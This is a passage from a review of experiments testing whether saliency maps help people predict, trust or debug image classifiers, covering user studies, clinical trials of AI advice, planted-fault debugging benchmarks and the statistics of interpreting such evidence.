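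Images can also make the task harder. The simulated AI used one region and one simple feature, while a trained network may combine several regions and respond to textures that viewers cannot name. Viewers who are shown the correct location probably also struggle to work out the rule a trained network uses, because participants in the fox experiment seem to have had the same trouble.

Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether a map with 70% overlap is merely useless or worse than no map. The study by Colin and colleagues offers a hint, because it compared maps unrelated to the network with no maps. Accuracy with the unrelated maps was three to four percentage points lower for the huskies and foxes, but slightly higher for the leaves.

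### Language models as stand-ins for participants

Human experiments take time to design and run, so some researchers have replaced the participants with language models. *ConSim* (2025), a method for testing explanations of text classifiers, gives a language model examples of a classifier's outputs with explanations and asks it to predict further outputs. *ConSim* presents the results as an approximation of human studies, not a replacement, and cites earlier work in which the conclusions from simulated and human participants tended to agree.

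In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended these tests and found that the simulated participants could largely ignore the explanations. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts by design, so a language model that always gave the true class would have scored 50%. On several datasets, language models scored above 70% when given only the task and the class names. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors without any information about it, presumably because the same texts misled both.

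Adding explanations improved the scores only slightly. In one task, a language model had to predict whether a classifier would label a biography as a dentist's, a physician's or a surgeon's. One method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", and another with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", which counted against the class. Both led to an average score of 0.712. Explanations made a clearer difference on harder tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance.

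*ConSim* tries to prevent this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1". Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut by testing a dummy explanation that only named the class behind each label. It gave the language model no information about how the classifier works, yet it beat every real method. They recommend including such a dummy in every test of this kind, using several language models, and choosing more texts that the classifier gets wrong.

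People can take similar shortcuts, as when participants in the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues assumed that the network would be right. But a language model may also lack the limits that determine whether a map is useful to a person, such as forgetting the training images, missing a difference between two heatmaps or looking only at the colours. Simulated participants would overstate a map's usefulness if they lacked these limits, and understate it if they could not read heatmaps.

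Poché and colleagues did not test explanations of images, and their language models had at most 15 billion parameters and used no step-by-step reasoning. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they might also solve more of the tasks from their own knowledge. Before relying on simulated participants to judge saliency maps, researchers should give people and language models the same images and check that both benefit from the same maps.

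For now, simulated participants are best suited to trying out a study design before running it with people. They often save only a modest amount of money. Kim and colleagues paid $70 for a Grad-CAM study with 50 people, and Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at $50.

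## Whether maps improve decisions and reveal faults

People usually look at saliency maps to decide whether to accept a model's output, or to find out what is wrong with the model. They seldom need to predict the output, because they can run the model and see it. A map improves decisions if people follow the model more often when it is right or less often when it is wrong. To measure this, researchers need a comparison group that sees the prediction without a map, because an accurate prediction improves decisions on its own.

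### Guessing ages with good and faulty maps

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) had 1,058 online workers guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. Some workers also saw a network's estimate, and some saw a saliency map as well. The network was about as accurate as people. It had done better than earlier human guesses on half of the photographs and worse on the other half.

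Chu and colleagues paired every map with an age estimate from the same network, but only the good maps explained that network. The good maps, made with integrated gradients, mostly marked the eyes, nose, mouth and facial lines. The faulty maps came from a second network, trained on photographs in which the brightness of the background revealed the person's age, and they often marked the background. The random maps showed blobs near the edge of the picture, regardless of the face.

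| Shown with the photograph | Average error in years | Rating of the maps, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | – |
| Estimate | 8.4 | – |
| Estimate and good map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Estimate and faulty map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Estimate and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |
| Estimate from an AI called Pat, with a picture of Pat | 8.0 | – |

The estimates made people more accurate, but none of the maps changed their accuracy significantly. Workers who saw faulty or random maps followed the estimates about as closely as workers who saw no map. The average error was the same whether the AI came with a good map or with a name and a picture, which reveal nothing about how it works.

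The experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. The results for trust are less certain. According to the confidence intervals, good maps may have moved guesses up to 1.08 years closer to the estimates, and random maps may have moved them up to 1.48 years further away.

The ratings suggest that many people did not take a map that highlighted the background as a warning. One worker noticed that the AI recognised faces poorly, but followed it anyway because the ages sounded mostly right. Even a good map does little to help people correct an estimate, because it can mark the wrinkles around someone's eyes but does not show what age the network inferred from them.

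### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave people a simpler decision: whether a ResNet-34 network had labelled a photograph correctly. Participants saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. The 320 participants saw either ImageNet photographs or photographs of 120 dog breeds. A third of the images had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered almost invisibly to make the network fail.

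One group saw only the confidence, and four others also saw one of these aids:

- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that maximises confidence in the class
- a map from a program that marks the most conspicuous object and does not use the classifier
- the three training images of the predicted class that the network represents most similarly to the photograph

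The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Shown in addition to the confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Conspicuous object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with similar images than with Grad-CAM, and the three kinds of map did not differ significantly from one another. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or similar images than with the confidence alone. Participants did not know that two thirds of the labels were wrong. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on the dog breeds.

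Ordinary use involves far fewer errors, so Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted the natural images according to how often each kind occurs. They compared people with an automatic rule that accepts a label when the network's confidence is high enough. On ImageNet, the rule made the right decision for 80.8% of images, people who saw the confidence for 84.8%, and people who also saw a map for up to 88.8%. The additional gain of about four points may have come simply from drawing attention to the main object, because the maps of conspicuous objects brought a similar improvement although they contain no information about the classifier.

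On dog breeds, the automatic rule was right for 81.1% of natural images. People did worse when shown the confidence alone or any of the maps. Most of them could not tell similar breeds apart, and a heatmap over a dog's body does not show them how the breeds differ. Showing people similar training images raised their accuracy to 82.9%. But on adversarial dog images, both maps and similar images tended to make people agree with the wrong label.

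Eleven machine learning researchers repeated the ImageNet task. The six who saw similar images averaged 76.7% accuracy, and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%. The groups are too small to establish the size of the difference, but expertise did not obviously make Grad-CAM more useful. A map's overlap with the object, measured by IoU, also did not predict whether people decided correctly. The correlation was 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and close to zero in the other cases.

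### Explaining a classifier's mistakes

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested whether maps help people make sense of errors. They told online workers that a classifier had mislabelled a photograph, gave them the correct label and asked them to pick the classifier's label from five options. In half the trials, the workers also saw five maps of the photograph: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad and three from extremal perturbation at different settings.

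In the first experiment, workers found the wrong label in 73% of cases with maps and 81% without them. The second experiment was stricter, with the same 200 images in both conditions and no worker taking part in both. Accuracy was again lower with maps, at 63% against 73%. Shen and Huang sorted the images by the probable cause of the error:

| Probable cause of the error | Images | Accuracy with maps | Accuracy without maps |
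|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier looked at only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| It named another object in the picture | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| It confused two things that look alike | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| It relied on the surroundings | 18 | 41% | 59% |
| The official label was wrong | 6 | 67% | 77% |

Maps significantly lowered accuracy for lookalikes and for errors caused by the surroundings. The second result is surprising because maps are supposed to expose reliance on the background. That result comes from only 18 images, but the same pattern appeared in the first experiment on 27 others.

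The experiment's design may explain part of the harm. Four of the five options were random ImageNet classes, so workers could often succeed by choosing the label that best matched the photograph. Seeing five maps at once may have distracted them from this strategy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that showing several maps at once can hurt performance, but weaker evidence about a single map that a user has learned to read.

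### Doctors and biased advice

In medicine, the most important question is whether a map stops a doctor from following bad AI advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. Physician's Weekly (2023) reported that clinicians read nine descriptions of patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. The first two cases had no AI advice, as a baseline. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians then received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received them without. The explanations were heatmaps over the patient's chest X-ray.

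Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one that, for example, diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The biased model's heatmaps could reveal the bias by marking irrelevant areas, such as bone. The table shows how the clinicians' accuracy changed, in percentage points, from a baseline of 73.0%.

| AI model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
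|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from biased predictions by about two points, but the difference was not significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The patient-safety site pslhub, in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), says the explanations failed to mitigate the harm. The heatmaps may have had a small protective effect, but they did not make biased advice safe.

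More faithful maps may not improve decisions. *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation* (2024) tested SmoothGrad, which its researchers chose from 16 methods for being faithful to the model. Thirty-five neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They graded 82.5% of cases correctly on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant ($p = 0.35$). The AI alone was right in 88.0% of cases, so the neurosurgeons with its help did about as well as if they had always followed it. To do much better, they would have had to recognise its errors, and the maps did not enable them to do so.

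A review can make maps look more useful than they are. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) collected 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They count 23 of the 34 studies that explicitly measured effects on decisions as positive, and cite the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example. Almost all of that rise came from the AI's prediction, so the count mixes the benefit of AI with the benefit of explaining it.

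Ud Din and colleagues also found that clinicians considered explanations useful in 20 of the 22 studies that asked them, but there was much less evidence that explanations protect clinicians from errors. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for instance by including cases that the AI got wrong. Two reported an improvement, two reported harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In both studies that reported an improvement, the researchers had designed the explanations to make clinicians question the AI. Most of the studies were also small, with ten clinicians or fewer in 33 of the 51. In the only trial during live clinical work, emergency physicians saw AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps and did not change their diagnoses.

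### Clinical studies of 2025 and 2026

The largest recent experiment compared maps with other explanations of the same advice. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs each. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence. One of the four groups saw nothing more, one also saw a Grad-CAM map, one saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and one saw a written explanation from a multimodal language model. The AI was right on ten of each person's 12 images. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed from the same people's decisions without AI.

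| Shown with the image | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction and Grad-CAM | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction and similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Grad-CAM changed little. People gained slightly more from correct advice and lost slightly more from wrong advice, as they would if the map made them a little more likely to follow the AI in either case. If $a$ is the AI's accuracy, $g$ the gain when it is right and $l$ the loss when it is wrong, the overall change is

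$$\Delta = a\,g - (1-a)\,l$$

This is zero when $a = l/(g+l)$. For Grad-CAM, that is $15.3/(9.5+15.3) = 0.62$. If the effects stayed the same, people would be better off without an AI that was right on less than 62% of the images. The threshold for the prediction alone is 63%, so adding the map would hardly widen the range of models that are safe to use.

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Without AI, their first answer was right in only 11.5% of cases, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was largest with the prediction alone, although the differences between the types of explanation were not significant. Grad-CAM significantly raised the physicians' confidence, but the prediction alone did not.

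Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the physicians' expertise. But the physicians' accuracy started near 11.5%, so they could have followed much of the wrong advice without it falling noticeably. A comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task and relied more on the AI, gives the researchers' explanation some support.

A smaller study found a much larger benefit. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues published it in *European Radiology* in 2026, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the design. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice and Grad-CAM maps. For 30% of the mammograms, the researchers secretly moved the AI's recommendation by one category on a scale similar to the one radiologists use to grade suspicion of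 cancer.

When the altered advice appeared before the radiologists had made a decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases without maps and 32 of 180 with them. When it appeared after an initial reading, they wrongly changed their minds in 61 of 180 cases without maps and 31 of 180 with them. The benefit was greatest for the least experienced radiologists, who followed wrong early advice in 41.7% of cases without maps and 20.0% with them, but each experience group had only two radiologists.

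The order of the readings may account for part of the improvement, because the radiologists always saw the maps last, after seeing the same mammograms twice. A greater problem is that the researchers created the errors by changing the recommendation rather than the network. If the map still explained the network's original output, it may have exposed the false recommendation by contradicting it. When a network makes a real mistake, its map explains that mistake and may make it look convincing. The trial by Jabbour and colleagues used models that were themselves biased, and found that the maps gave no significant protection against their errors.

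*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) also reported benefits from annotating scans, though the annotations may not have been saliency maps. In this trial, 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with both its prediction and annotations on the scan. The annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, particularly on difficult cases with bleeding. Rejecting correct advice harmed performance more than accepting wrong advice.

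*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the version in *The Lancet Digital Health* and reports that correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a right diagnosis by 84%. That figure compares annotated advice with no AI, so it includes the effect of the prediction. Gaube and colleagues refer only to annotations, which could be outlines from a program trained to locate bleeding. Such outlines show a doctor where to look, but do not necessarily show what drove the prediction. The trial therefore supports marking suspected bleeding on a scan, but provides little evidence about attribution methods.

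### Debugging with planted faults

Developers use maps to look for faults in a model. They can study many images, alter the model and test their suspicions, so a map that doesn't help with a single decision might still help them find a fault. Researchers test this by planting faults and checking whether maps reveal them.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, divided faults into those in the training data, those in the model, and those in the images it is given after training. In one test, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird pasted onto sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The maps showed that the network relied on the background. In another, they gave some training images wrong labels. The maps of these images looked much like those from a network trained on correct labels, so they were not a reliable way to find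 the mistakes. Guided backpropagation and similar methods also failed to reveal that a network's upper layers had been scrambled, as they had in the group's earlier randomisation tests.

The researchers then asked people to act as quality testers and decide whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for sale. Participants saw photographs, predicted labels and maps from sound and defective networks. Nguyen and colleagues note that participants relied heavily on the labels and not on the maps. A tester can easily reject a network that calls a beagle a poodle, but if a network uses a shortcut and still labels every test image correctly, as it may, the tester could detect the fault only from the map.

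Even the successful test with backgrounds had an advantage that developers often lack, because the researchers knew which fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) removed this advantage in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a text tag, a stripe or a background blur to training images of one class, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. This produced flawed networks that verifiably relied on the addition, which they compared with sound networks trained without it. Their three measures compare maps as follows:

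| Measure | Maps compared | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of a known shortcut | The flawed network's map of an image with the shortcut, and the shortcut's true position | Similar |
| Cause for concern | The flawed and the sound network's maps of an image without the shortcut | Different |
| False alarm | The flawed and the sound network's maps of an image with the shortcut | Different |

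When the shortcut was visible and the user knew about it, some methods could confirm that the network relied on it. They did poorly on the blur, which has no clear position to mark. When the image didn't contain the shortcut, the maps of flawed and sound networks looked too similar to reveal the problem. Some methods also marked a visible shortcut for sound networks, which had never learned to use it, so a user who checked for a tag could find it highlighted and wrongly blame the network.

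The second measure is demanding. If an image has no tag, a flawed network has to base its answer on something else, and a faithful map should show what that is. That map may be nearly the same as a sound network's. The attribution method would not be wrong, but the user would still get no warning of the flaw.

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) put a red square in the corner of every training image of a sheep and trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows. The network relied on the square and often misclassified sheep without it as cows. For one such error, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. It could not show that the missing square caused the error, because a map can only mark what is in the picture.

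To find the cause, Bacha and George searched for the training images that most influenced the wrong answer, then mapped which pixels in those images mattered. The most influential images were sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square. This demonstration covers only one planted shortcut, but it shows that saliency maps can be more informative when a developer applies them to the training data as well as to the misclassified image.

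### Planted triggers and an edge detector

Stephen Casper and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of this kind in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet classifier, each of which made the network give a chosen wrong answer. The triggers were small patches, visual styles applied to the whole image, or ordinary objects. A tool succeeds on a trigger if it helps people discover it.

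Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on an easier version of the task. They used images that already contained a patch and measured how closely each map matched the patch's true position. As a control, they used an edge detector, which does not use the network. Most of the methods did not consistently beat it, and occlusion did best.

Occlusion has an advantage here because a single compact patch decides the answer. Covering that patch changes the output sharply, and no second patch can take its place. Maps also score better when they leave the rest of the image blank, so faint specks elsewhere can lower a method's score even if it gives the patch the highest values. Even so, a developer who does not know about the patch has to notice it among everything else the map marks.

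The benchmark also supplied images containing the trigger, which a developer would not normally have. If nobody suspects that a certain patch changes the output, the test images will probably not contain it, and no map of those images can reveal it. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested tools that generate new images to make the model give a chosen answer. In principle, these tools can produce a trigger that is missing from the developer's data.

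### Shortcuts found in real models

Maps have nevertheless exposed faults that ordinary accuracy tests missed. In the best-known case, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used the PASCAL VOC photo collection to compare a deep network with an older type of image classifier based on Fisher vectors. LRP maps showed that the older classifier often responded to the lower left corner of horse pictures, where about a fifth of them had a tag naming their source. The test images had the same tags, so relying on them did not lower the classifier's measured accuracy.

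The team also checked what the maps showed by editing images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the picture as a horse. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) added a way to search for such cases. A program groups the maps of all images in a class by similarity, so a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of maps. The tagged horses formed a group of their own. This approach suits shortcuts that appear in the same place in many pictures. A shortcut based on a blur or a change of colour would probably be harder to find.

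The horse case is strong evidence that maps can reveal an unsuspected fault. The tag was visible, compact and in a fixed place, and it appeared in the images the team examined. A person could see at once that it had nothing to do with horses.

In other cases, investigators had reason to suspect a fault before they made a map. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, studied networks trained on X-rays of infected patients from one set of sources and uninfected patients from another, so a network could do well by recognising the source. The networks were much less accurate on X-rays from other hospitals, which was the first sign of a fault. The maps then helped to find the cause by highlighting text markers and areas outside the lungs. The researchers altered such features in the X-rays and confirmed that they affected the output.

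Selvaraju and colleagues likewise supported their maps of doctors and nurses by counting the men and women in the training images and retraining the network on a more balanced set.

Ribeiro and colleagues measured how much a map can help people find a fault they have not been told about. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. The classifier had mislabeled two of the images, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing LIME explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a feature the classifier might be using, and ten trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and three trusted it.

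The study had no control group that looked at the pictures a second time without maps, so the maps may not explain all of the improvement. Students could also have inferred the role of the snow from the two errors, and 12 had found the shortcut without any map. But the improvement was large. As in the horse case, the shortcut covered a visible part of the image, and the students could name it as soon as they saw it marked.

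## What a low or moderate success rate implies

When people choose between two options and guess whenever they do not know the answer, an accuracy of 60% means they knew it only about one time in five.

### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a participant knows the answer in a share $q$ of trials and guesses evenly between two options in the rest. Half of the guesses are right, so the accuracy $p$ is

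$$p = q + \frac{1-q}{2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = 2p - 1$$

With $p = 0.6$, $q$ is 0.2. Out of 100 answers, the participant knew 20 and guessed 80, and 40 of the guesses were right. For any chance level $\gamma$, the formula becomes

$$q = \frac{p - \gamma}{1 - \gamma}$$

Psychologists and vision scientists routinely use this correction. *Low-priority items are held in visual working memory* applies the two-option version to memory for colours. *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers* uses the general version and notes that researchers usually justify it by treating guessing as an independent process.

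In the cat and horse experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues, the correction lowers accuracy from 60.7% to 21% with maps and from 55.1% to 10% without them. This makes the same small gain look like a doubling, so corrected figures should be reported with the originals. The correction also assumes that participants guess evenly, but here they did not, because they expected the network to be right. They predicted only 36.7% of its misses, which the formula converts to −27%, an impossible share.

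Whether a success rate could be due to luck also depends on the number of answers. Someone who guesses between two options gets at least 6 out of 10 right 38% of the time, but at least 60 out of 100 only 3% of the time. With 10,000 answers, even 51% would be significantly better than chance. A statistically significant result is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the effect may still be too small to matter.

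### Comparisons other than guessing

Beating chance is a low standard. People who see useful maps should also do better than people who see no map or a random one, and better than someone who always gives the most common answer. The maps themselves should outperform an edge detector.

Researchers can also correct for what people achieve without maps. If people's accuracy is $p_0$ without maps and $p_1$ with maps, the maps remove a share $(p_1 - p_0)/(1 - p_0)$ of the errors. In the study by Colin and colleagues, Grad-CAM removed 54% of the errors on huskies and wolves, and the plain gradient removed 39% on leaves. On foxes, errors were 15% more common with Grad-CAM than without maps.

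### How far a map should move a suspicion

Suppose a developer suspects that a network relies on a hospital's tag in X-rays. As an illustration, assume that 10% of such networks do. The map marks the tag in 70% of the networks that rely on it (the detection rate) and in 40% of those that do not (the false-alarm rate). Bayes' rule gives the probability of a shortcut after the developer has seen the map:

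$$P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{marked}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} \approx 0.16$$

$$P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{not marked}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9} \approx 0.05$$

Among 1,000 networks, 100 use the tag, and the map marks it in 70 of them. The map also marks the tag in 360 of the 900 networks that ignore it, so only 70 of the 430 networks with a marked tag use it. A developer who trusted every map would judge 61% of the networks correctly, compared with 90% for one who always answered "no shortcut".

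The starting probability matters as much as the map. If half of all such networks relied on the tag, a map that marked the tag would raise the probability that a given network relied on it from 50% to 64%, and a map that didn't mark it would lower that probability to 33%.

The next table compares four hypothetical methods, again with a starting probability of 10%. The third column is the average of the share of faulty networks in which the method marks the tag and the share of sound networks in which it does not.

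| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Average success | Probability if marked | Probability if not marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 65% | 16% | 5% |
| 0.20 | 0.01 | 60% | 69% | 8% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 90% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% | 10% | 10% |

Maps with a low success rate can still carry information. The method with 60% average success misses most shortcuts, but it raises so few false alarms that a tag it marks is stronger evidence of a shortcut than one marked by the method that succeeds 90% of the time. Only the method with equal rates gives the developer no information. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues concerns guaranteed rates in the worst case, so it does not imply that the two rates are equal for the networks people train in practice.

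People cannot necessarily rely on saliency maps that score above chance. The method with 65% average success is clearly better than chance, but most of its warnings are false. An overall accuracy or overlap score cannot show whether a method has this problem, because it does not give the detection and false-alarm rates separately.

More maps help only if their errors are independent. If they are, each image with a marked tag would multiply the odds of a shortcut by $0.7/0.4 = 1.75$, and ten such images would raise the probability from 10% to 97%. But a method that highlights sharp edges will mark a high-contrast tag in all ten images whether or not the network uses it, so the ten maps are hardly better evidence than one.

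### From the average to a single image

A method with an average of 70% might find 70% of the relevant pixels in every image, or it might produce a perfect map for 70% of images and a worthless one for the rest. In the second case, the method is useful for a single image only if the user can recognise the worthless maps.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 maps are perfect and the other 300 are worthless. A check that rejects 10% of the perfect maps and 80% of the worthless ones would accept 630 perfect maps and 60 worthless ones, raising the share of perfect maps from 70% to 91%. A check that rejects both kinds equally often would leave the share at 70%. Asking whether a map looks sensible is a poor check, because a faithful map of a network that uses a shortcut should look wrong.

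An average can also combine easy cases with hard ones. A doctor who knew only the average from the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues would trust the maps too little for enlarged hearts and far too much for pleural thickening.

### Rudin's argument against unreliable explanations

The difficulty of recognising errors is central to an argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to black boxes, meaning models that are secret or too complicated for people to understand. The argument runs as follows:

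1. An explanation cannot match a black box everywhere. If it did, it could replace the black box.
2. An explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot know when.
3. The user therefore cannot trust the explanations.
4. Without trustworthy explanations, the user cannot trust the black box either.

The claim that an explanation must fail somewhere applies best to a simple model that imitates a complicated one, such as LIME's linear model. It applies less well to a plain gradient map, which gives the correct slopes at one image without imitating the network. The map is incomplete because it leaves out everything else, but that doesn't make it inaccurate.

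Rudin separately objects that a saliency map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In one example, the maps of a dog photograph for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Rudin also criticises researchers for showing only the map for the correct class, since this hides the problem.

Even a 90% match between an explanation model's predictions and the original model's may overstate how well the explanation works, because the two models can agree while using different information. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts from age and criminal history whether someone will be arrested again. Race is correlated with both, so an explanation model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions even though the original model never uses it.

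A method that is wrong 10% of the time can still be trusted for some purposes. In the table of imaginary methods, the one with 90% success raised the probability of a shortcut from 10% to 50%. That is good reason to test a network, but not enough to reject it. Rudin has in mind high-stakes decisions with no further check, where a probability of 50% is a poor basis for action.

People can also base their trust in a model on evidence other than explanations, such as its accuracy on new patients. However, accuracy is an average too, so a doctor still has to decide whether the prediction for one patient is wrong.

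Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) offer another reply in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*. They point out that people rely on human experts' explanations in medicine, even though these often do not describe how the experts reached their judgements. This comparison weakens the demand that a saliency map perfectly match how the model reached its output, but it does not show that saliency maps are as useful as a colleague's explanation, which a doctor can question further.

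Rudin proposes using models that people can understand directly instead. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this as a rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. With an interpretable model, the explanation would match the model, but people could still misread it. In the user tests of BagNet and IsoPartFormer, whose explanations are part of the calculation, participants did no better overall than with Grad-CAM.

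### Explaining a single medical decision

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a related argument about medicine in 2021. According to Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, the three accept that explanations can help people understand a model in general, but reject them as a guide to individual cases because users often cannot judge whether the explanation for one patient makes sense, and so rely on unsupported intuition. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* draws on the same work to conclude that current methods cannot give doctors the reasons behind one patient's prediction.

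Cinà and colleagues reply that this problem mostly affects certain kinds of data, such as images, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own. If a map highlights a kidney, a doctor cannot know whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. In a health record, by contrast, a highlighted glucose level has a clear meaning. This is a good defence of explanations for health records, but it means accepting that the problem applies to saliency maps.

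They also argue that doctors already weigh conflicting evidence, such as a scan that suggests an infection and a blood test that does not, and could treat an explanation as one more piece of information. Doctors could also report strange explanations, which might expose a fault that affects many patients. Reporting them fits the critics' position, because it uses individual maps to learn about the model in general.

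Hatherley and colleagues instead rely on evidence about decisions, citing an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the AI's predictions alone. With the maps, they were also more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones.

This result counts against the claim that maps cannot help with individual decisions, and it is a good reason to show the maps in a similar setting, although several experiments in the previous section found no clear benefit. But people can make better decisions on average even if some of the maps are misleading, so the gain does not justify a doctor citing a particular map as the reason for a diagnosis.

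*Augmentation or erosion?* warns that a persuasive map may increase clinicians' trust without helping them tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. To counter this, Hatherley and colleagues suggest making users wait 30 seconds or form their own judgement before they see the AI's advice.

A poor map might still seem better than none if doctors were ethically obliged to use only explainable AI. Scholars disagree about whether this obligation exists. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a systematic review, found 27 publications that rejected it and 17 that supported it.

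### Weak evidence as a source of hypotheses

A saliency map that is too unreliable to confirm an explanation may still help researchers decide what to test. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) defend this use in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, a study of programs that learn to play Atari video games through trial and reward. They found 46 claims about such programs in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims were proposed explanations of a program's behaviour, but only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

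Some claims were impossible to test, such as the claim that a program had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend stating which objects the map highlights, what the program has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should result. Researchers can then change the game and check whether the program behaves as predicted.

They tried this on three hypotheses from two games:

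- **Aiming at a tunnel.** In *Breakout*, players bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The map highlighted a gap in the wall, which suggested that the program had learned to aim at such tunnels. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the highlight became weaker or stronger depending on the direction. It depended on the tunnel's position, not only on its presence.
- **Reading the score.** In *Amidar*, a maze game, the displayed score was often as prominent in the maps as the player's own figure. When the researchers changed the displayed score, the program played worse to varying degrees, but the maps stayed much the same.
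- **Watching nearby enemies.** Enemies in *Amidar* seemed to light up when they came close. Measurements over 1,000 frames found no consistent relationship, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on how strongly the map marked them.

The score experiment partly supports the maps. They drew attention to something that affected the program's play, but they could not show how it did so. The three hypotheses came from watching for striking or popular patterns, so the experiments do not show how often map-based hypotheses fail in general.

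Suppose the developer follows up on the map by editing the tag out of the X-rays, and this test has a detection rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. If the test's errors are independent of the map's, a positive result raises the probability of a shortcut from 16% to 79%, and a negative result lowers it to 1%. Without the map, a positive result would have raised the probability from 10% to 68%.

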